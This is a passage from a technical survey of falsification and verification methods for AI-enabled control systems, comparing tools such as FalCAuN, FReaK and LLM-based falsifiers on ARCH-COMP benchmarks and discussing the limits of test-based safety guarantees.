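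*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems (2024)* replaces the neural controller with a simple linear program that imitates it. ARIsTEO and FReaK approximate the whole loop rather than only the controller.

### Asking a language model for the next input

Two tools from 2026 use a large language model as the optimizer. LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives the language model the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. Each run includes its robustness, some output values, and the "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness. The language model returns one new input. GLLMPro, which took part in the 2026 competition, requests up to eight inputs at once and discards duplicates and invalid ones before simulating.

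The names turn out to matter a great deal. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues first gave gpt-5-nano only numbered inputs and robustness values. It needed 25.2 simulations on average to make the car exceed 120, and failed in one of ten attempts. With the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average. No numerical optimizer can know before its first run that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. (The benchmark is also public, so the language model may have encountered it in training.)

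The advantage is smaller where names give little information about the physics. With gpt-5-mini, a stronger model, the tool found a violation of the main requirement for the neurally controlled magnet in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Each round on the car model took 82 seconds on average, so the approach makes most sense for slow simulators.

### What remains for the next requirement

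A run's output doesn't depend on the requirement. A tester who saves every run can compute its robustness for a new requirement without simulating again, and may find that an old run already violates it. Beyond these recordings, the methods leave different things behind:

| Method | Access it needs | What else could serve a new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, CMA-ES | inputs and outputs | nothing |
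| Bayesian optimization | inputs and outputs | nothing, but the tester can refit the model to recomputed robustness values |
| ARIsTEO, FReaK | inputs and outputs | the approximation of the system |
| FlexiFal's decision tree, OGAN | inputs and outputs | nothing, since both learn from robustness |
| Reinforcement learning | outputs during the run | little, since the agent has learned to violate one requirement |
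| Gradient-based search | the network and linear approximations of the rest | how outputs respond to inputs near the recorded runs |
| FalsifAI | the activity of the neurons | the record of patterns already tried |
| Compositional falsification | the network, separate from the rest | the misclassified images |
| Language models | names and ranges of the signals | the description of the system |

DiffTilt, which Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) present in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, aims at reuse from the start. It trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on up to 4,000 random runs. The model learns to produce plausible pairs of inputs and outputs, and the tester never retrains it. For each requirement, a small second network learns to score such pairs, with a higher score for lower robustness. DiffTilt then shifts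 the diffusion model towards high scores by multiplying the probability of each pair by

e^(βS),

where S is the score and β sets the strength of the shift. Suppose one run in a thousand is a violation, and every violation scores 0.3 higher than every other run, with all the others scoring the same. With β = 20, the value used for the automatic transmission, violations become e⁶ ≈ 403 times as likely relative to the rest, and their share rises from 0.1% to about 29%. As in black-box checking, the simulator confirms every violation.

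The shift helps only if violations tend to score higher than other runs. On the gear requirements, where the scores are often flat, DiffTilt found no violation for two of the four. It did much better on a long requirement for five cars in a line, which it refuted in 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. These averages exclude DiffTilt's 4,000 training runs. Since it needed about 100 fewer simulations than FReaK for this requirement, a tester would have to check about 40 similar ones before DiffTilt needed fewer runs in total.

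## Which falsifiers find violations with the fewest simulations?

Most of the evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2017 (Abate, Althoff and colleagues, *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*). In its falsification category, tools of every kind described so far search the same models for violations of the same requirements. The tools with the lowest simulation counts are FReaK, which searches a linear approximation of the system; CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning; and GLLMPro, which gets inputs from a language model. Each has refuted some requirements in fewer than ten simulations on average. FalCAuN, the only entrant that learns an automaton, often takes hundreds of simulations, and random sampling needs fewer on most requirements.

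### How the competition counts

In 2026, each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The falsification rate is the number of trials that ended in a violation. Khandait and colleagues also give the mean and median number of simulations, but only over the successful trials, so these figures understate the simulations needed by a tool that either succeeds early or not at all. On the magnet with a neural controller, for example, ARIsTEO succeeded in three of ten trials, after 25 simulations on average, and ForeSee succeeded in all ten, after 73 on average. If ARIsTEO's seven failed trials ran to the limit, it used 10,575 simulations to find three violations, or 3,525 per violation.

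The mean number of simulations can also be misleading. On another version of the magnet requirement, ARIsTEO's ten successful trials took a median of 9 simulations and a mean of 141.5, so a few very long trials account for nearly all the simulations.

With only ten trials, a falsifier's success rate can also vary a lot by chance. ForeSee refuted the requirement that a car stay below 120 km/h in all ten trials in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024), in five in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), and in eight in 2026, although its developers describe the same settings each time.

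The limit on simulations matters most for tools that start slowly. In *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) allowed 300 simulations per trial and asked for 50 trials. FalCAuN needed 448 simulations to refute the 120 km/h speed limit in 2026. With a limit of 300 simulations, five of the nine requirements it refuted that year would count as failures.

The competition doesn't rank tools by running time, because participants use their own computers. Ernst and colleagues add that simulation typically takes up most of the time, though its share depends on the tool and the model. For Part-X, a variant of Ψ-TaLiRo, simulation ranges from 39% of the total time on one model to 96% on another. A count of simulations also leaves out the time FalCAuN takes for model checking.

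Even the simulation counts aren't entirely uniform. The count for NNFal, an early version of FlexiFal, excluded the simulations that produced its training data. Ψ-TaLiRo must split one simulation budget among all the requirements for a model. Four of the averages for 2025 exceed the limit of 1,500 simulations, with FReaK at 1,724 on one requirement and FlexiFal between 4,000 and 7,000 on three others.

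### A floating magnet under two sets of rules

Participants can enter each model in two formats. In the free format, they choose the shape of the input signals, within broad limits. In the fixed format, the organisers prescribe how many constant segments a signal has.

The magnet example shows how much the input format matters. It comes from a demonstration by MathWorks, the maker of Simulink. The neural controller holds the magnet above an electromagnet, near a reference position that the tester can move during a 40-second run. Whenever the magnet is outside a margin around the reference, a stay of at least one second inside the margin must begin within the next two seconds. For a reference of 2, the margin is 0.065. In the free format, the reference can jump every three seconds. In the fixed format, it has exactly three constant segments of about 13 seconds each.

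| Tool | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 39 | 277 |
| ARIsTEO | 25 (3 of 10) | 129 |
| ATheNA | 198 | 53 |
| ForeSee | 73 | 127 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 367 | 76 |
| GLLMPro | not entered | 158 |
| FReaK (2025) | 2 | 37 |

The table gives the mean number of simulations, and every tool succeeded in all ten trials unless noted otherwise. Random sampling needs fewer simulations than ATheNA, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo in the free format, but the most of any tool in the fixed format. The averages suggest that about one random input in 39 violates the requirement when the reference can jump often, but only one in 277 when it jumps twice, probably because each jump is another chance to disturb the magnet.

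ATheNA moves in the opposite direction, possibly because of its hand-written score, which rewards a low reference at second 20. In the fixed format, second 20 belongs to the middle one of three segments, so the score directly controls a third of the input. In the free format it may control much less. (Nobody has tested this explanation.)

One of the competition's two harder versions of the requirement widens the margin to 0.085 for a reference of 2. In the fixed format, GLLMPro was the only tool in 2026 to refute this version in every trial, after 170 simulations on average. ForeSee refuted it in five trials and Ψ-TaLiRo in none.

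The other version keeps the reference close to 2 and sets three conditions on the magnet during the first three seconds. No tool refuted it in the free format in 2026, but ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo refuted it in every trial in the fixed format. The free format also allows three constant segments, so the tools could have found the same violations there. They missed them because of the signal shapes their users had chosen.

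### A steam condenser with a recurrent network

The other neural controller in the competition is a recurrent network that regulates a steam condenser. The tester can vary one input between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

In 2021, seven tools tried this in the free format and three succeeded. Breach varied the timing of input pulses and found a violation in 48 of 50 trials, after 129 simulations on average. S-TaLiRo combined simulated annealing with a local search that follows gradients, and needed 62. The tool zlscheck also follows gradients and needed the fewest simulations, 2.1, but its developers had first rewritten the model in their own programming language, so it wasn't testing a black box. In the fixed format, with 20 segments of 1.75 seconds, none of the tools found a violation.

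In 2025, FReaK found a violation of the requirement in the free format in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. It didn't enter in 2026, when none of the five tools with a result found a violation, although one exists.

FalCAuN was among the unsuccessful tools in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Since at least 2024, it has used three input letters (3.99, 4.00 and 4.01), each lasting one second. The successful methods could time their input changes more freely, which may explain why they did better. However, frequent changes alone are not enough, since the reinforcement-learning tool falsify could change its input ten times a second in 2021 and still found no violations.

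Since 2025, the competition has also included five artificial systems, each a single neural network with no separate controller or physics model. Their developers trained each network on runs that satisfy a formula, so that violations would be hard to find. No tool has yet found a violation of the second system's requirement.

### FalCAuN in the competition

FalCAuN first entered ARCH-COMP in 2021. Waga has co-authored every yearly report since, including *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022) and *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023). In 2026, FalCAuN has results for 13 requirements, all in the free format. It can't compete in the fixed format because it joins its control points with straight lines instead of holding each value constant.

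This excludes a fuel controller and the five artificial systems, which exist only in the fixed format. The gear requirements contain time windows of a tenth of a second, much shorter than FalCAuN's two-second steps. The F-16 aircraft model takes only starting angles, so it has no input signal to divide into letters. FalCAuN also has no result for the magnet, and Khandait and colleagues give no specific reason. None of these missing results counts as a failure.

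The table gives the mean number of simulations over successful trials for all 13 requirements. If any of the ten trials failed, the number that succeeded is in brackets. FReaK's numbers are from 2025, and CRLFal's are from the fixed format. In the five-car requirements, a gap is the distance between two neighbouring cars.

| Requirement | FalCAuN | Random sampling | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | FReaK (2025) |
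|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 448 | none | 473 (8) | none | 31 | 5 |
| Car: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 128 | 8 | 52 (7) | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| Car: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 35 for 4 s | 501 | 74 | 108 | 187 | 34 | 7 |
| The same, speed below 50 for 8 s | none | 251 | 252 | 545 (9) | 53 | 6 |
| The same, speed below 65 for 20 s | 449 | 185 | 149 | 249 | 35 | 6 |
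| All three 3,000 rpm requirements together | 616 | 59 | 163 | 66 | 43 | 6 |
| Five cars: last gap at most 40 | 198 | 10 | 39 | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Five cars: last gap reaches 15 in every 30 s | 38 | 15 | none | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Five cars: first gap stays small, or last gap grows large | 61 | 78 | 14 | 62 | 14 | 6 |
| Five cars: last gap stays at 8 or more for 5 s, again and again | 474 | none | 523 (8) | none | 44 (8) | 177 |
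| Five cars: all four gaps above 7.5 | none | 338 (7) | 102 | 232 | 40 | 111 |
| Steam condenser: pressure within limits | none | no result | none | none | no result | 45 |
| Pacemaker: number of paced beats within limits | none | 572 (8) | none | 201 | no result | no result |

Random sampling did better than FalCAuN on nine of the twelve requirements for which both have results. In Waga's own experiments, by contrast, black-box checking refuted about twice as many requirements as a random sampler. The competition used different input shapes and requirements. Its random sampling isn't limited to the few input values that FalCAuN uses, and several of its requirements are easy to violate. The engine limit, for example, takes eight random inputs on average to violate.

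FalCAuN did best on the 120 km/h limit, which it refuted every time, while random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo never did. The car only just reaches 120 km/h within 20 seconds at full throttle. Tools that pick from a continuous range rarely get close enough to full throttle, but for FalCAuN it is one of the six letters in the input alphabet. FalCAuN also refuted the requirement about keeping the last gap at 8 or more, but the organisers' check did not confirm those violations.

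FalCAuN's ten successes in a row may be weaker evidence than they appear. For all nine requirements it refuted in 2026, the mean number of simulations equals the median. The simplest explanation is that all ten trials ran identically, in which case ten successes or ten failures are no more informative than one. In 2026, FalCAuN failed in all ten trials on the requirement on all four gaps, which it had refuted in nine trials out of ten in 2025, after about 1,019 simulations on average.

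For eight of the nine requirements, the 2024 count is exactly twice the later one, with the same alphabet and step lengths. A different way of counting seems much more likely than eight identical improvements, so the lower counts are not good evidence of progress.

### FalCAuN against Breach

Breach competed against FalCAuN in 2021 but has no results in the competition reports since 2024. The 2021 results include two sets of figures for FalCAuN. One counts every simulation towards the limit of 300, and the other leaves out the simulations used to build hypotheses. Each cell gives the number of successes out of 50, followed by the mean number of simulations.

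| Requirement | Breach | FalCAuN, all simulations count | FalCAuN, learning is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 | 50, after 11 | 0 | 48 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm | 50, after 2 | 5, after 180 | 29 |
| Engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 35 | 50, after 98 | 1, after 290 | 50 |
| Engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 | 49, after 113 | 0 | 50 |
| Engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 65 | 50, after 94 | 0 | 50 |
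| Five cars: last gap at most 40 | 50, after 3 | 48, after 161 | 50 |
| Five cars: last gap reaches 15 | 50, after 1 | 50, after 43 | 50 |
| Five cars: first gap small or last gap large | 50, after 3 | 48, after 156 | 50 |
| Steam condenser | 48, after 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed below 120, fixed format | 0 | 46, after 171 | 50 |

Breach begins with up to 64 inputs made only of extreme values, then tries other inputs spread across the whole range, and starts optimising after 100 simulations. It therefore refuted the speed limit, the engine limit and the five-car requirements before it began optimising. FalCAuN used the same extreme values as letters for most of these models, but it had to learn an automaton before it could use them well.

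The last row shows the opposite result. In the fixed format, the throttle and brake can each change every five seconds, so a 30-second run has twelve values and 4,096 combinations of extreme values. Breach tries at most 64, which is probably why it never found the violation, although the competition didn't test this explanation. FalStar, a tool that starts with a few extreme values and gradually allows finer changes, found the violation in all 50 trials, after 33 simulations on average. A tool can therefore exploit extreme values in the fixed format without learning an automaton.

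Waga's earlier comparison with Breach concerned something that the competition doesn't measure, namely how running time grows with the number of requirements.

### Violations that failed the check

FalCAuN's results for the three 3,000 rpm requirements need a further correction. In 2021, Ernst and colleagues began to rerun and independently check the submitted inputs. Of the 172 violations FalCAuN had reported for these requirements, 12 passed the check.

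The others were near misses, with an average robustness of about 18. A violation requires the car to reach a certain speed while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm throughout. One sample at that speed is enough to show that the car reached it, but the engine can exceed 3,000 rpm undetected between samples. This suggests that the engine did so in these cases, and a robustness of 18 would then mean that it peaked at about 3,018 rpm.

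FalCAuN can now record the highest and lowest values between samples. According to Khandait and colleagues, recording these values prevents such errors as long as the requirement contains no nested time operators. The gap requirement whose violations went unconfirmed in 2026 contains three time operators, nested one inside another.

Other tools also had problems. One result for Breach was invalid because someone had miscopied the requirement. A file on the competition's website gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. At one point, the checking program rejected correct results because it used wrong time limits carried over from an earlier year.

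### When does learning an automaton pay off?

Waga has directly tested one explanation, that an automaton is worthwhile when there are many similar requirements. In his experiments, checking eighteen similar requirements took no longer than checking two. The competition can't measure this advantage because each tool has to refute every requirement separately.

FalCAuN needed 501 simulations for the first of the three 3,000 rpm requirements. ForeSee needed 510 for all three, an average of 170 each, and FReaK needed about 20, or 6.5 each. If FalCAuN could refute every further requirement of this kind with a single confirming run, a rough calculation puts its total below ForeSee's at the third requirement and below FReaK's at about the ninetieth. Both estimates are optimistic for FalCAuN, because it failed on the second of the three requirements even with 1,500 simulations, and FReaK could also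 reuse its approximation of the car for the next requirement.

A second explanation is that automata help find violations that take a long sequence of discrete choices. Waga's comparison with random sampling supports this, most clearly for the requirement about a narrow speed band. The evidence for an advantage over optimisers is weaker. FalCAuN found a violation of the 120 km/h limit, but Breach and FalStar also found it quickly, just by trying extreme values. Separating the two effects would require giving an optimiser the same alphabet as FalCAuN and comparing them on requirements that only a long and varied input can violate.

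An automaton may also help when robustness gives the search little guidance, as with requirements about gears. Black-box checking refuted all twelve of Waga's gear requirements, and his sampler refuted none. But the competition results suggest that gear requirements aren't necessarily hard. In the fixed format, random sampling refuted all four of the competition's gear requirements in every trial, with averages ranging from 1.5 to 74 simulations per requirement. FalCAuN has no results for these four, so any advantage over optimisers here remains a conjecture.

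For a single requirement, FalCAuN usually needs more simulations than the alternatives, as the table shows. How much this matters depends on how long each simulation takes. At 30 seconds per run, FalCAuN would take about 3.7 hours to refute the 120 km/h limit, while FReaK would take about two and a half minutes. The difference would hardly matter on the ordinary transmission model, which runs much faster than real time.

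The reasons FalCAuN fails on particular requirements are less certain. Violating the 3,000 rpm requirements takes moderate throttle, but FalCAuN can choose only 0, 50 or 100, which could explain why it never reached 50 km/h in time. Rerunning it with more throttle values to choose from would test this.

The pacemaker fits that explanation less well. ATheNA's hand-written score rewards keeping the requested heart rate low for the whole run, and the lowest allowed rate, 50, is one of FalCAuN's letters. GLLMPro found violations in the fixed format after fewer than five simulations on average, which suggests that a simple input is enough. Yet neither FalCAuN nor ForeSee found any violations.

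## What does a search that finds no violation show?

In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN never found the pacemaker's violation, although random sampling usually did. A tester outside a competition usually has no results from other methods to compare with, and knows only that the learned automaton meets the requirement and that the system behaved like the automaton in every test. Waga's algorithm then reports that the system meets the requirement, though he notes that this verdict is not always correct.

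### From a safe automaton to a safe system

The verdict is correct if five claims are true:

- The hypothesis meets the requirement.
- With the chosen letters and time steps, the system behaves like a Mealy machine with finitely many states.
- That machine has at most n states.
- The system has passed every test that a bound of n states calls for.
- If no word of letters leads to a violation, no allowed input signal does either.

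Model checking covers every word, so the claim about the hypothesis is reliable. The claims about states and tests together imply that the hypothesis and the system are equivalent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that, for the W-method, equivalence means equal outputs on every one of the infinitely many inputs.

It's hard to justify a useful bound on the states of a car, though. A simulator has finitely many states because it runs on a computer, but if ten 64-bit numbers describe the car, there may be up to 2⁶⁴⁰ states, more than 10¹⁹². Peled and colleagues suggest counting only what matters for the requirement, because a large system may behave like a small machine in that respect. This works well for one feature of a telephone switch but helps less with a speed limit, because speed is itself a continuous quantity.

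Guessing a small bound on the number of states is risky. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Ten forgotten variables could therefore multiply it by 1,024.

Generous bounds make the tests unaffordable. The smallest automata in Waga's experiments had about 20 states and four input letters. Allowing for ten more states means trying every middle part of 11 letters from each state, or about 84 million words, even if one separating word is enough. At 30 seconds per run, that takes 80 years. The cost can grow faster still if the tester reaches one machine only through another. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calculates that one extra state could then multiply the cost by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, in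 a case with three letters and 20 states. (That is the worst case. The increase in the experiments was far smaller.)

Testers often skip these suites, but those who run them can draw a precise conclusion without knowing n. If the three-state hypothesis from the worked example passes all tests for up to ten states, either the system meets the requirement or it has more than ten states.

Even a perfect automaton leaves open what the system does between samples and on inputs that no letter stands for.

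### The combination lock

The number of tests grows so quickly because of machines that work like combination locks. Such a machine has a line of states, with the violation only at the end. In each state, one letter leads to the next state and every other letter leads back to the start. With four letters and an unlocking word of length 10, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 words to try. If each letter takes 2 seconds in a simulator that runs in real time, trying them all takes about eight months. If the unlocking word has length 15, there are more than a billion words.

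Peled and colleagues use these locks to prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose a tester has applied fewer than 1,048,576 letters in total and has seen only "ok". Then at least one ten-letter word has never occurred in the tests. The lock that opens with that word would have given the same responses as a harmless machine that always outputs "ok", so the tester can't tell which of the two it is testing, however it chose the inputs. Automata learning doesn't help, because every output is the same until the lock opens, and the hypothesis therefore has a single state.

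The proof relies on the outputs not showing whether some of the letters are correct. If the robustness fell with every correct letter, a tester could find the letters one at a time, with at most 4 × 10 = 40 runs. Similarly, hill climbing worked so well on the toy car because the car's speed showed when a change had helped. The dormant network that Younesi and colleagues hid in a robot's controller gives no such feedback before it activates.

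Peled and colleagues call the locks pathological and show that most machines are much easier to test. For almost all machines whose next states and outputs are chosen at random, separately for each state and letter, a test of polynomial length finds the error if there is one. This is because a few letters are enough to get from one state to another, and even fewer to tell two states apart. Cars are different, since they need many steps of acceleration to get from standstill to 120 km/h. Even for random machines, the tester needs the exponential suite to be certain that there is no error.

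### A more plausible assumption about faults

No finite set of tests can rule out every faulty machine. If the longest test has N letters, a system may behave perfectly for N letters and fail on the next one. Every guarantee therefore depends on a fault domain, the set of machines that the tester considers possible. Traditionally, this is the set of all machines with at most a certain number of states.

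Vaandrager and Melse bound a distance instead of the number of states. They assume that each state of the real system is at most k letters from a state that one of the hypothesis's access words reaches. A fault may then add many states, but each must be within a few steps of a known path.

This allows for far more states. Take a hypothesis with n states and l input letters. Its states have nl transitions, and the access words use n − 1 of them. The other nl − n + 1 could all lead to new states, each of which could lead to l more. With k = 2, the system can have up to

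n + (nl − n + 1)(1 + l)

states. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a model of a TCP server with 55 states and 13 letters, for which the limit is 9,309 states. The traditional assumption with two extra states would allow 57. For a 20-state automaton of a car with four letters, the limit rises from 22 to 325.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and the related Wp-method, which FalCAuN offers, already cover the larger domain without any change to the tests, although nobody designed them for it. Some newer methods that use fewer tests do not cover it. In one example, a suite of five tests for a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin catches every faulty version with up to three states, but misses a five-state version that goes wrong on the inputs coin, push, coin, push.

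The combination lock is still out of reach, because its last state is ten letters from the start. But the amount of testing needed now depends on how deep a fault lies rather than how many states it adds. Vaandrager and Melse consider it an open question whether real faults are shallow. In experiments they cite, researchers inserted faults into a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and Wp-method found more of these faults than random tests did, even among faults outside the assumed domain. A car could well have deep faults, for example if small errors in its controller add up over a long descent.

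Knowledge of the system can shrink the suite further. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) study systems that return only errors after the first error, so a test can stop there. If the tester also knows in advance exactly which words lead to errors, the suite for a toy security protocol shrinks from seven words to one. A crash could be treated as such an error when testing a car, since the tester doesn't need to know how the car responds to inputs afterward. The guarantee then holds only for systems that behave as assumed.

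### Probably approximately correct

A tester can avoid assumptions about states by accepting a weaker conclusion. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) replaces each equivalence test with random samples. If the hypothesis and the system agree on all of them, the hypothesis is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, it is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs.

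The number of samples comes from the formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use for recurrent networks. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the first test takes 369 runs, each on a random word. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least 1% of words passes one run with a probability of at most 0.99, and all 369 with a probability of at most 0.99³⁶⁹, or about 2.5%. This is half of the permitted 5%. Later tests share the other half, so they need more runs, and the tenth takes 993.

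If the hypothesis meets the requirement, it is wrong on every word that violates the requirement. So the tester can conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of words violate the requirement. A tester could draw the same conclusion about that one requirement without the automaton, by running 299 random words and seeing no violation. But the automaton's guarantee covers all requirements at once, as long as they use the same letters.

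The 1% refers to words drawn in the same way as the test words. If the tester picks each letter uniformly from an alphabet of four, the chance that a word begins with ten full-throttle letters is less than one in a million. A driver joining a motorway may produce such an input every day. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which applies Angluin's sample size to neural networks, likewise states its guarantee for one fixed distribution and assumes uniform sampling. Drawing the test words from recorded traffic would make the result more relevant to ordinary driving, but not to attacks that use deliberately chosen inputs.

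The other limitation is that the guarantee allows the hypothesis to be wrong on up to 1% of words. For the lock, that is more than 10,000 of the 1,048,576 words, and a single one is enough to open it. A tester who tries 369 random words has a 0.04% chance of hitting that one, so the hypothesis that the lock never opens will nearly always pass. The guarantee will still be true, since the hypothesis is wrong on just one word in a million. Angluin describes a similar case, in which a learner has to identify one secret binary word. With 20 digits, exact identification can take 1,048,575 equivalence queries. A learner that only has to be approximately correct needs a number of samples proportional to the word's length, but if it never sees the secret word, it may name another word that it hasn't ruled out.

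For a fleet of cars that makes 10,000 trips a day, a limit of 1% still allows 100 violations a day. With a limit of one in a million, the first test needs about 3.7 million runs, which take three and a half years at 30 seconds each.

Optimization-based falsifiers usually offer no guarantee if their budget runs out before they find a violation. *Part-X* (2021) describes this as a major limitation that prevents their use in certification procedures. Its algorithm estimates the probability that violations exist and identifies the regions of the input space where they may occur.

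### Black-box checking as a test

Pellen and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a bound on the number of states. They regard black-box checking as a form of testing meant to find bugs quickly, so they don't count this against it. When their version finds no violation, it reports that it found no evidence of one. A confirmed violation doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

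Pellen and colleagues used the method to find 94% of the violations in a set of industrial benchmarks from 2019 that are hard to learn in full. But in the 2026 competition, FalCAuN failed to refute four of 13 false requirements. When FalCAuN finds no violation in a simulated physical system, that is therefore weak evidence of safety, at least with the input letters and the limit of 1,500 simulations used in the competition.

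Waga observes that when a search finds no violation, an optimizer leaves very little behind, whereas black-box checking leaves an automaton that could help explain the failure. For instance, if a car's speed never exceeds 90 km/h in the automaton, the letters may be too coarse or the words too short to test a limit of 120 km/h.

### Proofs that need the equations and the weights

Reachability verification can prove that a system with a neural controller is safe, but it is not a black-box method, because it needs the equations of the physical system and the weights of the network. It begins with a set of starting states, such as all speeds between 30 and 30.2. The program computes a set that contains every output the network could give for these states, and then a set that contains every state the system could reach before the network's next output. It repeats this until the end of the time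 window. If none of the sets of reachable states contains an unsafe state, the system stays safe throughout the window from every starting state in the original set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on twelve systems. In one system, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons each drives a car that follows another. The car in front brakes, and the gap must stay above a safe distance for 5 seconds. All four tools proved that it does for infinitely many combinations of starting positions and speeds. The fastest tool took 0.12 seconds and the slowest took 3.2 seconds, much less than a single 30-second run of a real-time simulator.

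Other systems were harder. The table shows how many seconds each tool needed for a proof. "Undecided" means that the tool ran but found neither a proof nor a violation.

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | no result | undecided |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
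| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 | no result | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | no result | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | no result | undecided |

The computed sets have to contain every reachable state, so they are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with each step. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable while its computed set grew rapidly. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, and CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor safe by using 1,024 of them. JuliaReach could handle only a starting set with a hundredth of the original width in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume.

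The networks, which Sasaki and colleagues describe as fairly simple, have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. A controller that reads a camera image is far larger. The scenarios are also narrow. In the car example, the car in front always brakes in the same way, whereas a falsifier could vary that car's behaviour throughout the run.

A proof also applies only to the system as modelled. Three of the tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and in that model the controller fails. Black-box checking is similarly limited because it usually tests a simulator rather than the car.

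### What would turn a pass into a proof?

A limit on the automaton's error would be enough. Suppose the automaton predicts the car's speed as a number or a narrow range, and the real speed is within 5 km/h of the prediction for every allowed input and at every moment. If every prediction then has a robustness greater than 5 km/h, the car meets the requirement, because Fainekos and Pappas showed that changing a signal by less than its robustness doesn't change the verdict.

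The simple car from the section on optimizers, with its three throttle values, is an example. Full throttle leads to 122.5 km/h, so a limit of 130 km/h leaves a margin of 7.5 km/h. If all three throttle values are off by one unit, the speed is off by at most 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 = 1.225 km/h.

With the letters 0, 50 and 100, a throttle value can be 25 units from the nearest letter, which may change the speed by about 31 km/h. An automaton that predicts the speeds correctly for all 27 words therefore proves nothing about the values in between. With ten evenly spaced letters, the greatest distance is about 5.6 units and the speed changes by at most 6.8 km/h, which is less than the margin of 7.5 km/h. An automaton that predicts the speeds correctly for all 1,000 words would then prove that the car stays below 130 km/h for every possible throttle setting.

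The factor of 1.225 comes from the car's equations, which a black-box tester doesn't have. The tester could estimate the factor by changing the throttle slightly in some runs and measuring the effect. But a neural controller may react much more sharply to an untested input, so the estimate could be too low.
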